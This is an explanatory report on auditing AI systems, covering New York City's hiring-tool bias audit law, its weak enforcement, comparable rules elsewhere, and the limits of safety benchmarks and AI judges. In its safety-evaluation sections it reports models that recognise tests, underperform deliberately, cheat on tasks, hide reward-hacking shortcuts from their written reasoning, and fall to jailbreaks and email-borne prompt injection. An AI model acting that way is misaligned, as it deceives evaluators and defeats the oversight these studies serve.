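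Many tools give scores instead of selecting anyone. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 500 of each score above the median, and the employer interviews the 100 people with the highest scores, of whom 80 are men. A woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's, but the ratio the auditor must calculate is 1.00, which indicates no difference between the groups.

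The law also doesn't require auditors to check much of what could make a hiring tool unfair, such as whether it predicts who will do the job well or how it treats older or disabled applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the choice of groups, the metrics and the reliability of the data among the law's problem areas. Their firm, Eticas.ai, makes software for complying with the law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who have carried out audits under the law, argues that a purely mathematical view of bias cannot capture its effects.

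Employers have some freedom in choosing the evidence for an audit. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires records of the tool's real use, but these may come from several employers if the one relying on the audit has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that these employers need not hire for the same kind of job, so a law firm hiring paralegals can rely on an audit based mostly on records from shops hiring cashiers. If too few records exist, the auditor can use test data, for which the department sets no standards. An employer can also limit the records to one region or period, although the audit should explain why. An audit is valid for a year, so the version in use may differ from the one audited. *From Transparency to Accountability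 and Back* notes that the rules let auditors or standards bodies decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Above all, the law sets no pass mark. According to the department's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer complies once it has posted the figures, even if they show that its tool selects Black women at a third of the rate of white men. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the posted figures could help someone sue under them.

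The independence rule bars people from auditing a tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, such as shares. The employer or the vendor may still choose the auditor and pay the fee, and the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A member of the public who commented on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* argued that this new market of auditors should also be regulated.

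### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is not covered. So two employers can use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

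Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers complied. In the autumn of 2023, they had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law, but the figures cannot support that. An employer without a posted audit may:

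- use no such tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be keeping it private;
- have sent its notices to candidates by post or email;
- have posted the documents where the students did not find them.

Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but could not calculate a compliance rate, because they didn't know how many employers the law covered. Much depends on the employers' own judgement. In a follow-up survey, 23 of the 26 employers that replied said that the law did not apply to them, and another said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The sample leaned towards employers that recruit graduates of Cornell University, where the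 students were enrolled, and the law had been in force for only a few months.

In the audits that employers did post, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors have an interest in saying that bias is common, so their estimate should be treated with some caution. But selective posting could easily produce such favourable public results. If 50 of 100 honest audits found a ratio below 0.8, and employers posted only two of those along with all 50 others, 96% of the 52 public reports would be favourable.

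Employers have a financial reason not to post an audit. The penalty for using a tool without one is at most $1,500 a day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a posted ratio of 0.7 would help the plaintiff. One employer had taken its report down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer may have removed the report because it stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer when the researchers asked.

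### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The department had examined 32 companies' posted audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff went through the same set and identified at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. (Their firm sells such audits.)

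Two teams applied the same law to the same documents and got very different results, so the gap is evidence of unreliable checking more than of the companies' compliance. According to the Comptroller, this happened because the department used neither its formal workbook for such reviews nor its access to the city's technology office. The 17 potential violations are unconfirmed, and one company may account for several, so they do not show that half of the 32 companies broke the law. Because all 32 had posted an audit, the exercise could not detect employers that should have posted one and didn't.

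The department otherwise relied mostly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would not help applicants who never receive a notice, because they have no way of knowing that software rejected them.

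The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all 17 potential problems. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations.

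Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division that can handle complex data, and that its priorities include algorithmic decisions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Rules elsewhere

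Other governments have made different choices about what an audit should examine and who should do it.

| | What is examined | Against what | By whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools | No pass mark | An auditor hired by the employer or vendor | Yearly since 2023 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of the most powerful models | The Act's duties on safety frameworks | An auditor hired by the developer | Yearly from 2028 |
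| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | The Act's requirements | Usually the developer itself | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | The Act's duties, such as assessing risks to elections | An auditor hired by the platform | Yearly, already in force |

Illinois passed the first American law to require independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. California and New York State require such companies to publish safety frameworks but don't require anyone to check them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois audits apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026).

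Illinois requires developers to give auditors much more access than New York City does. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, and follow generally accepted auditing standards (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The auditor must also report whether the developer complied (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

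The audit's criterion is its weaker part, because each developer writes its own framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework has to address, including the assessment of catastrophic risks, safeguards and cybersecurity. An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but a company that keeps a modest promise can also get a clean report. The audit also does not cover bias or political slant, because the frameworks are about catastrophes.

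The EU's AI Act instead requires a conformity assessment, a check before a high-risk system goes on sale that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, the developer carries out the assessment, which makes it an internal audit with legal force. Some biometric systems, and products that already need outside certification, go to a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has vetted for competence and independence and continues to supervise. The developer still chooses and pays this body. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, whereas New York requires an audit only once a year, even if the system changes in between.

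These duties will take effect later than the EU had planned. The requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, on 2 August 2028. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to treating the auditor's independence as a separate problem. Platforms pay for their yearly audits, but a firm may not audit a platform if, in the previous year, it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is wholly positive, the platform has a month to say how it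 will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. The platform must later publish the report, though it can remove confidential information. Because the platform still picks its auditor, these rules reduce the pressure on an honest auditor but do not eliminate it.

### Whether audits should wait for better measures

A critic can argue that compulsory audits are premature. Different tests of bias in language models produce unrelated rankings of the same models, so if a law required a yearly bias audit of every chatbot, each company could look for the test on which its model did best. The auditor's signature would then give a weak measurement more authority than it deserves. Accrediting auditors would not help much, because accreditation can show that an auditor is able to carry out a procedure but not that the procedure measures fairness. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk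 systems because of a related concern that technical standards were unfinished.

Supporters of audits can reply that waiting does not produce better measures. Few companies will pay for auditors or hand over records until a law makes them. Wright and colleagues credit Local Law 144 with creating a market for auditors and a place to experiment with methods. Companies also had to produce audited accounts before accountants had settled every question about how to value a company.

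New York's experience supports only part of this reply. The law did create paying work for auditors. But the students found only 13 distinct reports, all from employers willing to show them. The city keeps no central collection, so researchers had to search hundreds of websites by hand. They can't tell from such data whether hiring tools are becoming fairer. A mandate would produce much better data if it required every employer that uses hiring software, including those that consider their tool exempt, to file its results with the city. Researchers would then know how many tools there are, and unfavourable results would be as visible as favourable ones.

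The critic's argument is strongest against certificates and pass marks. If a ratio of 0.8 became a legal threshold, employers would have reason to look for the data or cut-off that gives 0.81, and the ratio would become less informative. The argument is much weaker against a duty to count and publish facts such as how many Black women applied and how many the tool selected. Nobody needs a settled measure of fairness to record these numbers, and people with opposed ideas of fairness can use them.

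Some legislators have moved away from audits. Connecticut's SB5, which draws on New York City's law and takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated hiring tools but not to audit them, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider an employer's own bias testing when someone sues. That gives employers a reason to test, but the public may see the results only if a case reaches court.

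## Safety evaluation: from test scores to claims of safety

The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will check whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised to run. Whether passing those tests shows that a model is safe is a separate question. A system is safe if its use causes acceptably little harm. Fairness concerns how harms and benefits fall on different people, so a chatbot that gives every user the same dangerous medical advice may be fair but is not safe. Capability is what a model can do, and it can make a system safer or more dangerous. A more capable model misreads fewer prescriptions. But Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that GPT-5 writes far better than GPT-2 but may be less safe, because it could help someone design a weapon.

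Safety, like fairness, is hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as harm and how much of it to accept, and because nobody can observe safety directly. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) follows safety engineers in treating safety as a property that emerges from the interaction of technology, people and organisations, so harm can occur even when every part works as intended. The paper collects 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical qualities from 257 papers. Of these measures, 57% assessed the model, 43% assessed its output, and only 25% assessed how users and outputs interact (some measures did more than one).

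### From a passed test to a safe system

Suppose a chatbot refuses 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a safety test, and its developer concludes that the product is safe. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. The test items represent real use.
2. The scoring is right.
3. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.
4. The setting stays the same.

If all four hold, the chatbot will refuse about 99% of harmful requests from real users. Calling it safe also requires judging that failing to refuse the other 1% is acceptable. That failure rate may be acceptable for requests for insulting poems, but not for requests for instructions on making nerve gas.

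### Test items and real use

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite, gives the broadest evidence on how developers choose test items. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened out most of the irrelevant papers, and 29 experts then examined the remaining 522, accepted 445 and answered a set of questions about each. The benchmarks covered all kinds of abilities, and only some concerned safety.

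Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the concept they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% chose at least some of their items because they were easy to obtain.

Test items chosen for convenience can give misleading results. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that passes may still fail with larger numbers. Similarly, a safety test built from last year's published tricks for getting round safeguards provides little evidence of whether a model will withstand next year's tricks.

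These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only for known risks, typically with prepared prompts, and two looked for risks nobody had foreseen. In 68%, the model answered a single message and the test ended there. Such a test would not show whether a model gives out a poison recipe when a user spreads the request over ten harmless-looking messages.

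### From a pass rate to a risk

Yu and colleagues make ten proposals for better benchmarks. Three would widen the search for failures. Developers should state which risks a benchmark leaves out, look for new risks with automated searches and outside participants, and treat known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems. Four address the link between scores and harm. Developers should say whose values define harm, record the exact versions of the model and the AI judge, draw on real conversations, and revise the benchmark with the people it concerns.

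The other three proposals would turn pass rates into estimates of risk, with better grounds for rating severity and a fuller account of uncertainty. At present, 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly on the share of answers that pass or fail. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

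Suppose a chatbot refuses 98% of requests for help with poisoning someone and 90% of requests for abusive messages. Suppose also that a million real requests include 10 for help with poisoning and 1,000 for abusive messages. The chatbot will give about 0.2 harmful answers about poisoning and write about 100 abusive messages. The abusive messages are 500 times as frequent, although the refusal rates differ by only 8 percentage points.

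Risk depends on severity as well as frequency, since one answer that helps a poisoner may do more harm than 100 insults. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or policies on the use of AI. The formula also assumes that people's requests stay the same, but a determined attacker who learns of a weakness will repeat the request and tell others.

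Estimates of harm also depend on how many people use a system. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark about the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the benchmark's standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers attributed 59% of the relevant use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. A health authority could use that estimate to decide where to act first, but a parent choosing a chatbot should compare the quality of the answers.

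### Scoring, and audits of the scoring

A wrong scoring rule can turn good behaviour into a bad result or the reverse. Researchers often check a benchmark by editing its items. Rewording a question without changing its meaning should leave the answer alone, while changing the fact that decides the answer should usually change it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran such checks on five safety benchmarks with two small open models, and recorded five ways in which their own audit went wrong:

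- **Edits that never reached the model.** One edit changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring program did not read the changed field. The model therefore saw the original questions, and the benchmark would have looked perfectly stable.
- **Unreadable answers.** On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the program could read only 44% of one model's answers. It marked the rest wrong.
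- **The wrong scoring method.** A general-purpose program treated the stereotyped sentence in each CrowS-Pairs item as the correct one.
- **Broken pairs.** Analysing original and edited items as if they were unrelated made the margins of error too wide.
- **A misread result.** On *BBQ*, a fair model should not change its behaviour when the groups change. The audit's measure of sensitivity would be low for a fair model, but also for a broken benchmark.

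The team introduced a second scoring error while fixing the first, and noticed it only by inspecting the probabilities behind the scores. A regulator who received only the final scores could not have detected it. Li and colleagues therefore propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals. This result therefore does not show whether the benchmarks are sound, and a single case cannot show how common such scoring errors are.

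### Safetywashing

A correctly calculated score may still measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, weighting the benchmarks to separate the models as much as possible. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score meant safer.

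| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
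| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. A developer could therefore expect a larger model to score better on ETHICS without any work on safety, but also to flatter users more. Most of the bias tests had low correlations, so they are not prone to safetywashing, but this does not show that they measure bias well.

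An improvement can still help users even if the score correlates highly with capability. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine benefits from fewer false answers, whatever caused the change. The newer models in the sample may also have had more safety training, not just more computing power, and a correlation can't show which of the two raised their scores. But the finding weakens a company's claim that a higher score is evidence of special care. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capability, so that readers can judge such claims. Their figures cover models from 2024 and earlier, though Desai and colleagues later found a similarly mixed pattern.

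### Models that recognise a test

Test prompts often look artificial, with invented companies, tidy dilemmas and no typos. A model that has learned to recognise them may behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or may fail to show a dangerous ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluators could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before a model is released.

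This is a direct threat to the premise that a model behaves in use as it did in the test. Suppose a model grants 1% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the test items, the measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

In real use, the rate would be 10%. Adding more items of the same kind would not help, because averaging does not remove an error that the items share. Evaluators have to make the items more realistic or compare the test with records of real conversations.

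They can also read the reasoning that many models write before answering and look for remarks about being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes part of its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks to models' awareness of being tested and to deliberate underperformance. But written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what the model does, and Google's experience shows how training can weaken that link.

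### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

In training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the checks but does not solve the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's full report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

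If the 26% is treated as a rise from 100 shortcuts to 126, the shortcuts that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while those it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts even though the model was taking more.

This was a small run, not part of any released model. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Once people reward or punish a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they cared about. The law also applies to a safety benchmark that a developer uses as a training target.

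### A change of setting

A chatbot may pass a safety test and later gain access to its user's email. Someone can then send the user a message with hidden instructions for the chatbot to forward private files. The model is the same, but the system can now cause harm in a way that a test of the chatbot's answers could not have covered.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between answer formats, and that the size of the gap could not be predicted from one format alone. It also found that querying a model without a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps, gave a misleading picture of models that work as agents. The paper recommends testing a model in every setup its developer or customers intend to use. That is feasible for a company's own products but much harder for an open model, because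 anyone can build it into their own software.

Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing the safety factor from engineering. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 100 tonnes may design it for 200. A developer could likewise assume that a system will fail at least as often in use as it did in testing, and add a margin for unfamiliar users and settings. Engineers can base a bridge's margin on long experience of loads and collapses, but AI developers have much less experience to draw on, so their margin would rest largely on expert judgement.

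### What imperfect tests still find

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between pre-release test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". The gap weakens a pass more than a failure, because a pass is used to support a claim about all the conversations that nobody tested, and that claim depends on every premise in the argument. A failure can establish a fault by itself, provided that someone reads the answer and confirms that the program scored it correctly.

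Tests continue to find such faults in the newest models. Gray Swan, a company that designs safety tests and keeps the items private, publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the November 2026 report on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Attempts to get round its safeguards against helping with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and a 25% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests may resist every trick, but a developer should still not dismiss a failure rate of a few per cent, because attackers can try repeatedly.

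An inconclusive test can also justify action. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Treating a lack of proof of safety as a reason for caution makes sense when the possible harm is grave and the safeguard is a small burden by comparison. The same rule would block a useful product for very little benefit if it were applied to a chatbot that might write a clumsy joke.

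## Error margins, shared standards and field data

Whether a failure rate of 5.7% is really higher than one of 1.4% depends partly on how many attempts each figure is based on. Older fields of measurement have routines for this. A certificate for a laboratory weight gives its mass and the margin within which the true mass almost certainly lies. Hospital laboratories check their instruments against reference standards, such as frozen blood serum whose cholesterol content a national institute has measured. Outside organisers send the same sample to many laboratories, and any laboratory whose result is far from the rest has to find out why. Drug regulators keep monitoring medicines after approving them, because a trial can miss a slow or rare harm. The painkiller Vioxx had been on the American market for five years when a longer trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes,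 and its maker withdrew it in 2004.

AI evaluation has only parts of these routines. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should learn from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. It draws three lessons: metrics must apply to real-world performance, evaluators must keep refining them, and the field needs its own institutions and norms.

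### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a tool makes errors in about 10% of cases, and an auditor wants to know whether the rate differs between two groups by 2 percentage points. A rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

An auditor needs about 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² cases in each group, where p is the error rate and d is the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. For an error rate of 10% and a gap of 2 percentage points, that is 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² = 3,600. The 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% significance level and 80% power. The significance level means the auditor will raise a false alarm one time in 20 when the groups do not differ, and the power means the audit will find a real gap of size d four times in five. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16. Finding a gap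 half as large takes four times as many cases, or 14,400 in each group.

Only people who could suffer the error count as cases. For false positive rates, these are the people without the outcome, so if half of each group has the outcome, the auditor needs 7,200 people per group to get 3,600 cases. With only 200 cases per group, the margin of error on the gap is about 6 percentage points either way, so an auditor who finds "no significant difference" has not ruled out a gap of 5 points.

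Splitting people by several characteristics at once makes the shortage much worse. Adding four age bands to the 14 combined groups in New York's audits would make 56 groups, which would need 201,600 cases even if the groups were the same size. If one group makes up 0.5% of applicants, the auditor needs records of 720,000 applicants to find 3,600 of its members. With only 100 cases in each of two groups, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 12 points or more.

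Auditors can collect extra cases from small groups or combine several years of records. They can also use a statistical model that estimates each small group's result partly from data on similar groups. Such a model pulls unusual results towards the average, so it can understate the problem in the group that a tool treats worst.

More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If the auditor tests each of the 56 groups at the 5% level and the tests are independent, a tool that treats everyone alike will fail at least one test 94% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the 16 in the formula to about 35 and the cases needed per group to about 7,800. A company could exploit the correction by asking for so many comparisons that no gap counts as significant. Naming the most important comparisons before anyone sees the data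 prevents this and keeps the sample size manageable.

### Test questions are a sample too

Language models are usually tested with questions, and the margin of error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which covers all questions of that kind. They wrote *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* as guidance for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency.

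Suppose a model answers the same 160 of 200 benchmark questions correctly every time it is tested. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%, with no margin of error. But if the 80% is used to estimate its accuracy on similar questions, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on new questions. Repeating the test reduces the noise in a model's answers but does not make up for too few questions.

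Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each AI system. This can narrow the margins but requires more assumptions about the data. NIST's *New Report* gives the results for 22 leading language models. They averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but they answered each table question more consistently from one attempt to the next. Measuring consistency would also be useful in a bias test. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are demeaning, one prompt in ten may always produce a demeaning answer, or every prompt may produce one 10% of the time. A developer would look for different causes in each case.

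Even with a large sample, a ranking can be unstable when the top models' scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous answers.

### Checking the raters

Someone also has to decide whether each answer is biased. Evaluators check human raters by having two or more of them score the same answers, but the share on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two raters each call 10% of a chatbot's answers demeaning. Even if they chose those answers at random, they would agree 82% of the time, mostly on harmless ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

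κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such raters who agree on 90% of the answers have a kappa of 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Evaluators validate an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers compared by human experts, every judge's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was at least 33 points below its raw agreement. The correction for chance cannot explain the whole gap. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, but the judges with about 85% agreement had kappas of around 0.5. The raw figure excludes pairs that the humans called a tie, and the judges' handling of ties probably accounts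 for much of the difference.

A judge can also be consistent but biased. Norman and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders, so an impartial judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B missed that even split by 19 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, although both almost always repeated their verdicts on a second run. None of the judges had more than a tiny preference for longer answers, though this bias had been serious in earlier models. In essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that one or two readings by an AI judge gave a stable score, but that each judge had its own systematic error. Averaging more readings by the same judge makes the score more precise but doesn't correct that error.

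Evaluators without human ratings often check an AI judge's verdicts against those of a second judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this check on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had voted on. They ranked nine AI systems by the users' votes and by the verdicts of each of five AI judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the users. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each reversed six pairs, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15.

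The users had a clear preference in 23 of the pairs they compared. Haiku and Flash-Lite both matched it on the same 22 and made the same mistake on the other, so checking one against the other caught no errors. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Accepting Luna's conclusions only when Haiku or Flash-Lite agreed removed six of its seven errors, but left conclusions for only eight of the 23 pairs. Without the users' preferences, an evaluator could not have known which of these checks removed errors.

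The study was small, and the researchers dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, which they disclosed. The users' votes are also an imperfect standard, because each vote records one person's preference. When all three cheaper judges chose a winner, they all disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, but this would have happened only 3.5% of the time if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have chosen carelessly. Arena, which runs the site, reports a clearer fault in AI judges, which prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

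*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) shows how to guard against both problems. It scored each medical model using only judges from other companies, and had three people rate 50 items without seeing the judges' verdicts.

### Correcting a judge's score

A sample that both humans and the judge have scored can also be used to correct the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two properties of a judge to do this. Applied to demeaning text, sensitivity is the share of demeaning answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it passes. Then

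true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 13.5% of answers, the true share is 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%.

The correction can fail if the judge is worse at assessing some answers than others. Suppose that 10% of a second chatbot's answers are also demeaning, but that it often writes in a dialect the judge misreads, which lowers the specificity to 85%. The judge will flag 22.5% of its answers, and applying the first chatbot's correction will give 20.6%, about twice the true share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators justify using one correction for several models. Comparisons between social groups need the same justification. The formula also magnifies sampling error when the judge is inaccurate. If sensitivity and specificity are both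 60%, the divisor is 0.2, so any sampling error in the flagged share becomes five times as large.

### When both answers are reasonable

All these checks treat the human rating as correct. Raters sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking the word "not", and sometimes because they have different values or experience. Suppose 80% of disabled raters and 20% of other raters find it demeaning to call disabled people "inspirational". If one rater in ten is disabled, only 26% of the panel will object, and a majority vote will label the text harmless. Reporting the two groups' rates separately shows the disagreement and lets whoever uses the score decide whose judgement should count.

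A single rater may also think that two answers are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that making raters choose one answer permanently loses information. If half of the raters call a joke toxic, the group may be split between people who are sure that it is and people who are sure that it isn't, or all of the raters may think it depends on the reading and have picked at random. Guerdan and colleagues either let raters select every answer they consider reasonable or give them a "maybe" option with instructions for when to use it. A moderator can then remove anything that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a researcher can count only the clear cases.

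The rating method affects which AI judge looks best. In one test of toxicity ratings, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first of eight judges when raters had to choose one answer, and Mistral Small came seventh. When raters could select several answers, Mistral Small came first, and Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

### Would another laboratory get the same score?

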